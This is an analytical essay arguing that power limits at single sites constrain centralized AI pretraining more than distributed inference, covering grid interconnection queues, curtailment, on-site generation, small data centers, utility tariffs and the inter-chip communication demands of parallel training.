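# Why power limits bind centralized AI training more than distributed inference

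## Site limits, fleet limits and the argument in outline

Companies build and run large AI models in data centers, buildings full of specialised chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest campuses under construction will draw as much electricity as the world's biggest aluminium smelters, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an article by the research group Epoch AI. Utilities struggle to deliver that much power to one place. A common argument is that this limits training new models much more than everyday use, because training needs its chips close together and everyday use does not.

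### Three kinds of AI computing

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, by having the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, has 2 trillion weights and was pretrained on more than 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In each step of pretraining, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, the direction in which to change each weight to improve the predictions. The chips then update the weights, and the next step starts from the new ones. When thousands of chips share a batch, each has a gradient only for its own portion, so they must combine their gradients before the next step can begin. This exchange, called synchronization, could recur about every five seconds in a very large run.

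Inference means running a trained model to produce output, whether for customers or inside the laboratory. The weights stay fixed, so the chips answering one person's question don't have to exchange data with the chips answering another's. According to an opinion piece in Observer by an author who works on distributed training, one server with eight GPUs can run Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, while training it took more than 16,000 of the same chips wired together. Inference now takes more computation because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this kind of extra computation at the time of use as widespread among developers.

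Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), developers usually first continue the next-word training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers supply the scores. In newer forms, an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, can supply the score instead. In both cases, the model attempts tasks, and a group of chips called the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and generating one is computationally the same as inference, so RL combines inference with gradient computation.

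### From watts to computing

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, and it is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. A watt-hour is the energy of one watt sustained for one hour, so a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, an example from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) page *Measuring electricity*.

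A 1 GW data center running at full power for 100 days would use 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours. EIA puts US generation in 2025 at about 4,429 billion, so the run would take roughly a twentieth of one percent of a year's output. The country has enough energy for this, but it is difficult to deliver a gigawatt to one site continuously for 100 days.

Capacity, the most that a generator can produce, does not answer that question by itself. According to *Capacity vs. Energy*, by the grid operator ISO New England, coal and oil plants made up about 26% of New England's capacity in 2017 but produced 3% of its energy. Many generators are idle for most of the year, and a data center might use them. But a training run also needs power when the grid is strained. The following winter, a two-week cold snap forced some generators to stop or cut back, and New England came close to running short even though it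 had more than 32,000 MW of capacity and a forecast peak of 21,197 MW.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet-sized rack that packs 72 GPUs close together so that they can exchange data quickly, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Each rack draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives about 196 kilowatts of installed power per rack. Ten gigawatts can therefore run about 51,000 racks.

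Each rack can perform at most 3.6 × 10^17 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Training runs achieve only part of this peak, and the calculation assumes 30% over 100 days. The rows for smaller sites are scaled down from the 10 GW row.

| Power | Racks | GPUs | Peak speed | Computing in 100 days at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 GW | 51,000 | 3.7 million | 2e22 FLOP/s | 5e28 FLOP |
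| 1 GW | 5,100 | 370,000 | 2e21 FLOP/s | 5e27 FLOP |
| 25 MW | 125 | 9,000 | 5e19 FLOP/s | 1.2e26 FLOP |

Epoch AI estimated the 10 GW run at 100 times the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at the time. At that rate, a 1 GW site could do ten times Grok 4's training computation in 100 days, and a 25 MW site could do about a quarter of Grok 4's.

These numbers are rough. The training runs in Epoch AI's database reached between 17% and 55% of peak, which would put the 1 GW figure between about 2.7e27 and 8.7e27. Hardware and software also keep improving. NVIDIA claims in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that software alone raised performance per watt on one model, DeepSeek V4, by up to five times in a month, though this is a vendor's best case and concerns inference. The absolute figures will therefore become outdated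 quickly, but the ratios should stay accurate longer, since on the same hardware forty times the power does about forty times the computing.

### The two limits, and when they bind

The site limit is the most power a company can get at one site, meaning one data center or one campus of adjacent data centers that share a power supply. The fleet limit is the total across all its sites. A company with sites of 300, 200 and 100 MW has a site limit of 300 MW and a fleet limit of 600 MW.

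EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a non-profit electricity research institute, projects power demand at individual training sites separately from total AI demand. *Assessing the Energy Potential of Artificial Intelligence Data Center Sites* (2026), from the policy institute RAND, estimates a practical ceiling of about 4.2 GW for one grid-connected US site in 2030. The industry's total across sites is much larger than any single site. The 13 big US data centers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide, or a little over 1% each on average.

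A limit binds if relaxing it slightly, with everything else unchanged, would raise output; otherwise it has slack. Power isn't the only limit that can bind. Filling 1 GW takes about 5,100 racks at roughly $3 million each, or $15 billion, and a company that has the gigawatt but can afford only 3,000 racks would gain nothing from a bigger grid connection. Epoch AI reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on a podcast that the company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. This is one executive's remark about his own company, but it is some evidence that power is a binding limit for Meta, and cluster size is closer to the site limit than to the fleet limit.

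Let S be the site limit and F the fleet limit, and suppose for now that pretraining has to happen at one site. Let x be the power that a company would give its largest pretraining run if all of F were at one site. The site limit binds when x is greater than S, provided the company has the chips to use the extra power. When x is smaller than S, a larger site would not help. The fleet limit binds when the company has chips and useful work for more power than F. Both limits can bind at once, because inference can use the power that the pretraining run cannot.

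Dividing by F turns this into a comparison of shares. If a company wants to use 30% of its power for a single training run, and its largest site holds 20% of its power, the site limit binds. If it wants to use only 10%, the site limit does not bind, even if the company struggles to get more power overall.

### Four premises

The first three premises below support the claim that power limits bind pretraining more than inference. The fourth extends the argument to how much electricity limits AI as a whole.

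1. Large blocks of power are scarcer than the same total in small blocks. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes the demands of the biggest training sites as large, localized and hard to supply. The premise fails if small connections turn out to be just as slow or as expensive per megawatt. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, cites a simulation for San Francisco in which two hypothetical sites totalling 11 MW exceeded a transformer's capacity. It also fails if companies can generate several gigawatts on their own campuses and do without the grid.

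2. Pretraining must run at one site, or at a few well-linked ones. The reason is the synchronization at every step. Someone could refute this by pretraining a frontier model across many distant sites with little loss of speed or quality, and Epoch AI has a paper plan for doing so with 10 GW over 23 sites. The words "a few well-linked ones" need watching. Meta's Prometheus cluster, Lorica notes, already joins its buildings with a dedicated network spanning more than 100 kilometers. If several sites can work on one run, the quantity that matters is their combined power, and S in the condition above should be that sum.

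3. Inference need not run at one site. It would have to if one copy of a model needed more chips than a small site holds, or if sending requests to distant sites made answers unacceptably slow. Neither looks close. Llama 3.1 needs eight GPUs and a 25 MW site has about 9,000; newer models are larger, but that is a wide margin to use up. As for delay, Epoch AI estimates that spreading computing over a couple of dozen sites changes response times by about 25 milliseconds at best, when users already wait seconds for the first words of an answer. EPRI (2026) is studying sites of 5 to 20 MW beside substations with spare capacity, together with Nvidia and two property and construction firms, and aims to have at least five pilots in development by the end of 2026. That is a plan and not yet a result.

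4. The share of divisible work, meaning computing that can run at many distant sites with little loss, is growing. The author of the Observer piece takes this to be true of inference, though he has a professional interest in the matter. Epoch AI expects that much of a 10 GW cluster would in practice go to generating synthetic training data and RL rollouts. The premise fails if pretraining grows as fast as everything else, or if the RL trainer comes to need so many chips that it requires a giant campus of its own. A new training method that depends on heavy communication between chips could also reverse the trend, a possibility that Epoch AI itself raises.

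Growth in divisible work lowers x/F, the share of a company's power that it wants to use in any one run. If that share falls below S/F, the site limit stops binding. The fleet limit may still bind, because demand for inference can absorb whatever power is available. So even if all four premises are true, electricity can be scarce for AI, but the shortage would be of total power rather than of very large sites.

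### Two imaginary companies

Lorica asks why a developer should not replace one 1 GW campus with forty sites of 25 MW. Suppose one company, Campus, has the single 1 GW site, and another, Forty, has the forty small ones. Both have a fleet limit of 1 GW and can run about 5,100 racks, but Campus has a site limit of 1 GW and Forty has one of 25 MW.

The two are about equally suited to inference. Each of Forty's sites could hold more than 1,100 copies of a model that needs eight GPUs, and Forty can send each request to whichever site has room. Forty's sites might cost more to build. Power Progress' *Comment* (2026) gives $300–700 million for a facility of 10–30 MW and $5–15 billion for a campus of 200–800 MW. If the lowest cost in each range goes with the lowest capacity, and the highest with the highest, the small sites cost about a fifth more per megawatt.

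In pretraining, Campus can put 5e27 FLOP into one model in 100 days. One of Forty's sites manages 1.2e26 in the same time, so it would need about 4,000 days, or eleven years, to match Campus. Forty could train forty separate models at once, which might be useful for research, but they wouldn't add up to one large model. The Observer piece describes training scale as "closer to binary", meaning that a company either has the capacity for the next size of model or doesn't. That is slightly too strong, because a company with half the power can train for twice as long, but training for forty times as long is impractical.

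Suppose each company wants to spend half its power on one pretraining run, so that x is 500 MW. Campus has room to spare under its site limit, so only the fleet limit can bind. Forty can give the run no more than 25 MW, which is 2.5% of its power. A forty-first site would let Forty answer more requests, but its largest model would stay the same size. If Forty doubled the supply at one existing site, its largest model could use twice the computing. A 25 MW site in another state would likewise give Campus more inference but no more pretraining, although Campus currently has no use for a larger run.

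Forty's site limit would stop binding only if divisible work made up at least 97.5% of what it wants to do. Real companies fall between Forty and Campus, with several large sites and many smaller ones, so their site limits could stop binding after a much smaller shift to divisible work. If Forty could link its sites and pretrain across all of them with little loss, its effective site limit would be 1 GW, the same as Campus's.

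## How much power one site can get, large and small

At a gigawatt and above, there is good evidence for the first premise, that large blocks of power are scarcer than the same total in small ones. The evidence is weaker when the small sites would be newly built, because even 25 MW can be more than the local grid can carry.

### Large blocks from the grid

Interconnection is the process in which a utility approves a large customer and builds its connection to the grid. The utility has to check that its power lines, power plants and transformers (which change electricity from one voltage to another) can serve the new customer even in the worst hour of the year. If they can't, someone has to build more equipment before the customer gets full service.

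One way to avoid the building work is to use existing power plants that are mostly idle. For a hypothetical plan to spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites, Epoch AI used 2024 records to calculate the average unused capacity of US gas plants larger than 300 MW. The largest amount was 779 MW at the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, which generates about 2% of what it could over a year. The 23 plants Epoch AI chose, all in the eastern half of the country, have about 10 GW of unused capacity in total, with a median of 384 MW per plant.

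The table below cuts that spare capacity into blocks of different sizes. It assumes that a data center can draw on only one plant.

| Size of block | Blocks available | Total power in such blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 MW | 392 | 9,800 MW |
| 300 MW | 25 | 7,500 MW |
| 500 MW | 6 | 3,000 MW |
| 700 MW | 2 | 1,400 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 0 | 0 |

Any fixed supply of power provides less when it has to come in large blocks, but here the total falls quickly as the blocks get larger. Counting neighbouring plants as one site would raise the total a little. By Epoch AI's coordinates, the Sayreville and Red Oak plants are little more than a kilometre apart, and together they have 895 MW to spare, which is still less than a gigawatt.

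Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be ready to provide so much capacity, and uses them as a proxy for the power available nearby. Rock Springs also runs when the local grid is short of power, so its capacity isn't spare year-round.

A campus can draw on many plants through the transmission network, so transmission lines limit its power more than the size of any one plant. Most existing US lines can't carry several gigawatts. The highest-capacity ones, which run at 765 kilovolts with two circuits, carry 6–7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 10 GW campus would need more than one of these. John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, has said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". The US limits are partly due to geography and old equipment, since China, India and the EU have built direct-current lines, some of which carry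 more than 10 GW.

Large sites also face long waits for power. Epoch AI reports that connection requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. It says smaller requests take less time but gives no comparable figure for a 25 MW request.

Utilities also have reasons to prefer smaller customers. If a utility builds lines for a 1 GW campus and the AI company goes bankrupt or changes its plans, the utility has to find another customer of that size in that place, or its other customers pay for the lines. Replacing several small customers in different regions is easier. A huge customer also makes it harder to balance supply and demand on the grid. Epoch AI notes that large GPU clusters can change their power draw by hundreds of megawatts. Energy Exemplar's *How AI Data Centers Change Siting, Interconnection, and Capital Risk*, a software vendor's write-up of a webinar, says that a 1.2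 GW outage at the South Texas nuclear plant in 2024 significantly stressed the Texas grid. A gigawatt campus that suddenly switched off would cause a disturbance of similar size, but with a surplus of power instead of a shortage.

In Texas, requests for power from large customers totaled 474 GW in late July 2026, about 90% of it for data centers, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2026). Energy Exemplar counted roughly 470 GW in June, of which only about 9 GW, or 2%, had approval to switch on. One utility, Oncor, had more than 180 GW of requests in May (Kahrl and Frick, 2026, *Speed to Power*). These totals overstate demand because a developer can ask for power in several places and build in only one. A new Texas process is meant to separate credible projects from speculative or duplicate ones, according to Seyfarth Shaw. The speculative and duplicate requests may still slow down serious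 projects in the same queue.

The largest operating AI data center in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*. That is more than any single block in the gas-plant survey but well below the 4.2 GW that RAND estimates as the practical ceiling for one grid-connected site in 2030. Announced projects are much bigger, but they take years to develop. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* lists 3 GW in Georgia and 8 GW in Ohio among OpenAI's plans.

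### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

Utilities build the grid for its busiest hours, so they have unused capacity for most of the year. A customer that agrees to curtailment, which means cutting its draw when the grid is short of power, can use that capacity without adding to the peak. Epoch AI reports a 2025 estimate by Norris and colleagues that data centers could use 76 GW of existing US grid capacity if they agreed to throttle their GPUs for 22 hours a year.

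The 22 hours probably measure energy rather than time on the clock. They are 0.25% of the 8,760 hours in a year, and so round a percentage suggests that the study set the cuts at 0.25% of the electricity the new customers would otherwise have used. If so, the cuts would be spread over more than 22 hours, because many of them would be partial. A 100 MW site that dropped to 75 MW for 88 hours would give up the same energy as one that shut down completely for 22.

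Either way, the loss of computing looks small. If the $15 billion of racks at a 1 GW site last four years, 0.25% of one year's use is worth around $9 million. Waiting four years for a connection would cost far more. Epoch AI still counts the expense of idle hardware as a limit on the strategy, and Lorica suspects that batteries will often be more practical than pausing GPUs. Batteries would also help with the utility's main worry, which is that the site might not cut its power use when it promised to.

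Epoch AI takes the 76 GW as a point in favour of many dispersed sites, with data centers going wherever there is room. The figure is a national total, so it can't show that any one place could take several gigawatts. But curtailment helps large sites too. Le Xie of Harvard and his colleagues added facilities of 1 and 2 GW to a synthetic model that resembles the Texas grid. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* reports that more locations could host them if the data centers agreed to cut or shift their use when the grid was under stress. Since the modelled grid is artificial, the result shows that the mechanism works at that size, but not how many real locations could host such facilities.

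How much of this a company can use depends on the rules, which are changing quickly. PJM operates the grid in parts of the eastern US, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve its terms. Under PJM's older rules, a large data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait until every necessary grid upgrade was finished, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC then ordered an interim service that lets data centers beside a generator connect early if they accept interruptions until the upgrades are done.

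PJM was less successful with a broader plan to curtail large customers that don't have matching new generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's large-load proposal because it found that the curtailment plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new generators together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). One year is much shorter than 55 months, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, since construction follows the review.

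### Generating power on site

A company can also generate its own power. The first stages of Meta's Orion and xAI's Colossus ran on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power, according to Epoch AI. Colossus later moved to grid electricity in off-peak hours and used its own generators at peak times, which curtailed its grid use while keeping the GPUs running.

Generation next to a data center can shrink its request to the utility even if it covers only part of the load. *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (Morton, 2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000 MW data center next to 900 MW of generation. Under one of the new services, the data center could buy just 100 MW of firm supply, and PJM would plan lines and capacity for only that amount. In return, the data center must have equipment that limits how much power it can take from the grid, so it would have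 to shut down most of its computing if its own generators stopped.

Generators cost much less than the equipment and buildings they power. Lorica cites a CNBC report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators that can produce 1.7 GW, or $2 billion per gigawatt. Under Epoch AI's cost assumptions, the racks and buildings for a gigawatt cost about $24 billion, so generators at $2 billion per gigawatt would add about 8%, before fuel.

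Other factors therefore limit how much gas power one site can get. Several gigawatts of gas generation need a large pipeline, and Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power when it wrote. The Anthropic purchase could change that, but nobody has disclosed where the generators will go, and the company could divide them among several sites. Neighbours may also object. xAI faces one lawsuit over turbines that it allegedly ran without permits and another over noise and vibration, neither of them resolved as of Lorica's account in December 2026. The Belfer Center at Harvard also lists siting rules, asset ownership and regulatory oversight as difficulties.

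A site that leaves the grid altogether also loses services the grid provides, including steady voltage and black start (the ability to restart after a total shutdown). According to Energy Exemplar, a KPMG consultant estimates that providing these privately can cut the usable capacity of a self-contained site in Texas by 20–40%. If that applied to 1.7 GW of generators, about 1.0–1.4 GW would remain.

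Epoch AI describes off-grid generation as mostly a stopgap until the grid connection arrives. More recently, *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference described on-site power as moving from backup to permanent infrastructure. People who build or sell such systems have an interest in saying so, but the generator orders also suggest this shift. If on-site generation becomes permanent at gigawatt scale, the size of the grid connection will no longer set the site limit, which will weaken the first premise more than anything utilities are likely to do.

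### Small blocks that already have power

In September 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data centers of roughly 20–30 MW. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Anthropic had explored deals in the UK and the Nordic countries, OpenAI had looked in the Nordics, and both had discussed similar sites in the US. The reporting relies largely on unnamed sources and describes talks, not signed contracts. OpenAI told CNBC that it was building a "diversified compute portfolio", and Anthropic declined to comment.

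These two companies have already committed tens of billions of dollars to much larger projects, so their interest in 25 MW blocks is good evidence that they are short of power now and that small blocks are quicker to get. Jabez Tan of Structure Research, a market research firm, told CNBC that a few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical than waiting for a much larger block.

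These sites already exist and went through interconnection years ago, so a company that rents one skips the queue. This advantage comes more from their age than their size, and an old 300 MW site would offer it too if one were available. But there are more small sites to choose from. Energy Exemplar notes that data center projects used to ask for 20 or 40 MW. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) cites estimates of a few hundred data centers in that state, the vast majority under 50 MW.

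It is unclear how many of these sites an AI company could use. Most presumably have tenants, and a building designed for ordinary servers may not be able to cool racks that draw 132 kilowatts each. Anthropic reportedly signed a deal with the cloud company Nscale for about 460 MW in West Virginia, and replacing that would take more than 18 sites of 25 MW each. The CNBC report shows that one small block of power is easier to get than one large block. That is a weaker claim than the premise, which compares a large block with the same total in small blocks.

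Small existing sites also face less local opposition, according to Tom's Hardware. It reports that opponents blocked 45 US data center projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, over land, noise, electricity and water.

New small sites may not have an easy time either. The blocked projects were worth about $1.5 billion each on average. By Epoch AI's cost figures, that would buy a site of about 60 MW if it includes the chips, or about 170 MW if it covers only the building. If a few giant campuses raised the average, the rest were smaller still. So opponents are evidently stopping projects far below a gigawatt. Forty small sites would also affect more communities, and Lorica asks whether they would solve the problems of a big campus or only spread them. A state government can block large and small sites at once. Lorica reports that the incoming governor of Texas has pledged to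 pause new data center approvals.

### New small sites can overload the local grid

The simulation of two San Francisco sites totalling 11 MW comes from *Integrating Data Centers at the Edge*, a study by Garg, Long and colleagues from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. They modelled one feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, using a public dataset built to represent such circuits. A single transformer at the head of the feeder can handle 16 MVA (megavolt-amperes, here about the same as megawatts). The homes and businesses on the feeder already draw about 11 MW at peak, which leaves roughly 5 MW of headroom.

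In the study, adding a 10 MW AI facility running at 60% of its rated capacity and a 1 MW inference facility running at 80% raised the feeder's peak to 16.5 MW, just over the transformer's limit. Dimming buildings' lights and relaxing their thermostats during the busiest hours cut the peak by only about 0.2 MW, which by the paper's figures left it slightly too high. Also piping the data centers' waste heat to nearby buildings brought the total reduction to between 1.6 and 4.4 MW. The reduction was largest when the buildings' electric heating was least efficient, because the waste heat then replaced more electricity.

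This is a narrow overload, and the researchers offer a way to remove it. But their remedy requires a network of hot-water pipes, and they say its cost and construction time remain open questions. In the model, the buildings could use only 23% of the available heat. A neighbourhood feeder also may not be the right test, since a developer would probably connect a 25 MW site at a substation or on a higher-voltage line, where the equipment is larger. EPRI is planning pilots of 5–20 MW beside substations with spare capacity.

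In the second simulation, Energy Exemplar modelled a small 25 MW data center in Houston, narrowed the search to six possible connection points, and calculated how much additional power the network could deliver to each. The network had plenty of spare capacity at night but almost none at two or three o'clock on a mid-July afternoon. Energy Exemplar sells the software it used, so it has some interest in showing that siting is difficult, and its write-up doesn't give the spare capacity in megawatts. The pattern is still believable, because a hot city uses the most electricity on summer afternoons.

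In this model, Houston lacks power at certain hours, so the remedies are the same as for a large campus. A 25 MW site that had to leave the grid for three hours on a hot afternoon would need generators or about 75 megawatt-hours of batteries. Generators are harder to install in a city. Energy Exemplar says diesel backup is not an option in a crowded neighbourhood, which leaves fuel cells or batteries. It says such a site would also have to spend money on noise reduction and appearance that a facility in rural West Texas wouldn't.

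These models measure both a customer's size and whether the local equipment has room for it. Local capacity also mattered for a much larger customer in a rate study Lorica describes. Adding a 500 MW customer lowered everyone else's rates by about 6% where the infrastructure already existed, because the new customer shared its cost, and raised them by about 3% where it didn't.

### Rules that count small sites as large

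Many utilities now publish special prices and contract terms, called tariffs, for their largest customers. Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, studied 55 of these tariffs in 2026. Half set the threshold for a large customer at 25 MW or less, according to Lorica, so a 25 MW site would often get the same terms as a 1,000 MW campus.

The terms include upfront payments for studies of the customer's effect on the grid, deadlines for reaching full power and substantial fees for leaving early, according to Utility Dive's report on the same research. The median minimum contract in tariffs proposed since 2025 is 12 years, up from five in earlier ones, according to the American Public Power Association. That is a long commitment for a company that wants a small site to cover a temporary shortage of capacity.

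A tariff threshold determines what a customer pays and commits to, but doesn't by itself slow the connection. Thresholds range from under 1 MW to 150 MW, and Utility Dive reports that the average has risen sharply since early 2025. If it keeps rising, a growing share of new tariffs won't apply to 25 MW sites.

Many utility tariffs bar customers from dividing a large facility into smaller loads on nearby sites to stay under a threshold, according to the energy research group RMI. Lorica reports that PJM now has a similar rule, approved in October 2026, which treats related facilities within one mile of each other as one customer once their total demand reaches 50 MW.

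The one-mile rule has little effect on widely dispersed sites, since it would count forty sites in forty towns separately. Some tariffs add up a customer's load across all its sites, according to Utility Dive, so a company with many small sites served by one utility would count as a large customer. It could avoid this by spreading its sites among utilities, but it would then have to negotiate with each of them.

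Federal policy may end up being less strict for small sites. In June 2026, FERC (2026) suggested it would be reasonable to define a large load as a new customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts. A 25 MW site would fall outside that definition. If the queues and studies for large loads use FERC's definition, small sites would avoid them but would still have to pass any checks by the local utility.

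### How far the premise holds

The premise holds for now at a gigawatt and above. No AI site was operating at that size in September 2026, the gas-plant survey found no spare block that large, and big connections take years to get. A company that wanted 2 GW for one pretraining run could not have got it at a single site that year at any price.

The difference between sites of about 25 MW and sites of a few hundred megawatts is much less certain. Old sites that already have power are quick to occupy, but nobody has shown that a company can collect forty of them. New small sites need spare capacity on local equipment, and the San Francisco and Houston models suggest that it is often missing when it is needed. The most useful evidence would be waiting times for new connections of 25, 200 and 1,000 MW from the same utility. Without that evidence, the claim that small connections are faster per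 megawatt is plausible, but the companies' search for 20–30 MW sites supports it only for buildings that already have a connection.

How much power a company can get at one site depends more on time than on any fixed ceiling. A company that plans a few years ahead can raise its site limit by accepting curtailment or installing on-site generators. If Anthropic put all its 1.7 GW of generators at one site and kept a grid connection as well, its site limit could exceed that of every AI data center operating in September 2026. A company's site limit for 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its limit for 2030. The argument that power constrains pretraining more than inference is strongest over the next few years, while the large connections are still under construction.

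## Why pretraining needs fast links between chips

A company that could pretrain one model across forty small sites would have little need for a single large site. Whether this is possible depends on how much data the chips have to exchange, how often, and how long they can wait for it.

### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which each GPU runs its share of the batch through the model's layers to produce predictions. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which measures how much each weight contributed to the errors. The GPUs then combine their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which gives every GPU the same result, so all copies of the model stay identical after the update.

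Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA call this pattern bulk-synchronous (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*), because no GPU can start the next step until all of them have finished the exchange. Software can overlap some of the communication with the computing, but most large jobs still have a noticeable wait at the end of each step. The job also pauses occasionally to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights it can restart from after a failure.

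### Four ways to divide the work

A frontier model is too large for one GPU, and it has far too much training data for one copy of the model to process in a reasonable time. Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) describes the main ones.

Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications inside each layer among several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next calculation can start.

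Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The experts sit on different GPUs, so at every layer each GPU sends tokens to many others and collects the results, a pattern called all-to-all traffic. The design saves a lot of computing, but it makes the links more important because the GPUs finish their calculations sooner and have less work to do while they wait for data.

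Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different GPUs. Each GPU passes its output to the next, and the backward pass runs through them in reverse order. The GPUs process the data in small pieces, called micro-batches, so that they can all work at the same time.

Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a complete copy of the model and different data to process. The copies need to exchange only gradients once per step.

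| Kind | What the GPUs send | How often | Delay they can tolerate | Usual reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor | Partial results of a multiplication | At every layer, forward and backward | Millionths of a second | One rack |
| Expert | Tokens' intermediate results, to and from experts | At every layer, forward and backward | Millionths of a second | One rack |
| Pipeline | Output of a group of layers | Once per micro-batch at each boundary, forward and backward | More, if enough micro-batches are in progress | Neighbouring racks |
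| Data | Gradients for all the weights | Once per step | A fraction of a second | A campus, or further |

NVIDIA follows the same division, keeping tensor and expert traffic inside the rack and sending gradients over the slower links between racks. In its GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the other 71, according to NVIDIA. Each GPU's link to other racks carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. The link inside the rack is therefore eighteen times as fast, or nine times if the 1.8 terabytes counts traffic in both directions.

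Delay is another reason to keep tensor and expert traffic between nearby chips. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each needs one exchange in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, or 120 per step. Inside a rack, a signal takes about a microsecond, so the exchanges add about a tenth of a millisecond of travel time. Over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, a signal takes about 5 milliseconds each way, so they add 0.6 seconds. If the GPUs work through their share of the batch in ten micro-batches, each micro-batch repeats all 120 exchanges, and the delay grows to six seconds per step, which is longer than a whole step in a very large run. Gradients are exchanged once per step, so the same distance adds about 10 milliseconds for the round trip.

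Gradients are large because they contain one number for every weight. Van Berkel gives a formula from the research institute IMEC for the transfer time of an all-reduce, 2K(N − 1)/(N × B), where N is the number of participants, K is the amount of data each one holds and B is the speed of its link. When N is large, this is close to 2K/B.

If each rack holds one copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each of its 72 GPUs handles about 9.3 billion weights, or 19 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. At 100 gigabytes per second, exchanging these gradients with the other racks takes about 0.37 seconds. When a training step lasts several seconds, most of the exchange can happen while the GPUs are computing.

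NVIDIA reports that one of its software packages kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU when a DeepSeek-V3 training job grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. This is a vendor's benchmark on about 14 racks, and frontier runs use many times more racks. IMEC's model, which van Berkel cites, gives less favourable estimates. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it puts communication at 20% to 50% of training time, depending on the GPU generation.

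*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta thought the links between racks mattered enough to give each GPU 100 gigabytes per second to the other racks, twice the 50 in NVIDIA's reference design. The network that joins the racks has three layers of switches and uses 8–9% of the site's power, or about 13 MW.

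### Why bigger batches don't solve the problem

If the GPUs exchange gradients only once per step, a company could try to make each step longer by using a bigger batch. It would then need fewer steps, and slower links would be enough.

Increasing the batch size speeds up training only up to a point. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction to move the weights, and a larger batch makes that estimate more accurate. Doubling a small batch lets the model reach the same quality in half the steps, but doubling a very large batch adds mostly redundant information.

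The critical batch size marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use the following equation for the number of training tokens, D, that a model needs to reach a given quality:

D = Dmin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

B is the batch size, Bcrit is the critical batch size and Dmin is the fewest tokens that would be enough. Dividing both sides by B gives the number of steps, S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B), where Smin is the fewest steps possible at any batch size.

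| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Tokens needed, as a multiple of the minimum | Steps needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Suppose a company trains at the critical batch size and then gets ten times as many chips. If it makes the batch ten times bigger, each step takes as long as before, but the number of steps falls only from 2 times the minimum to 1.1 times. Training would take 55% as long and use 5.5 times as much computation.

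The other option is to keep the batch the same size and give each chip a smaller part of it. The computing in each step then takes less time, but the gradient exchange doesn't. In the DeepSeek-sized example above, if the computing took six seconds, eight times as many chips would cut it to 0.75 seconds, and the 0.37-second exchange would take about half as long as the computing. So a company that adds chips to a run also needs faster links.

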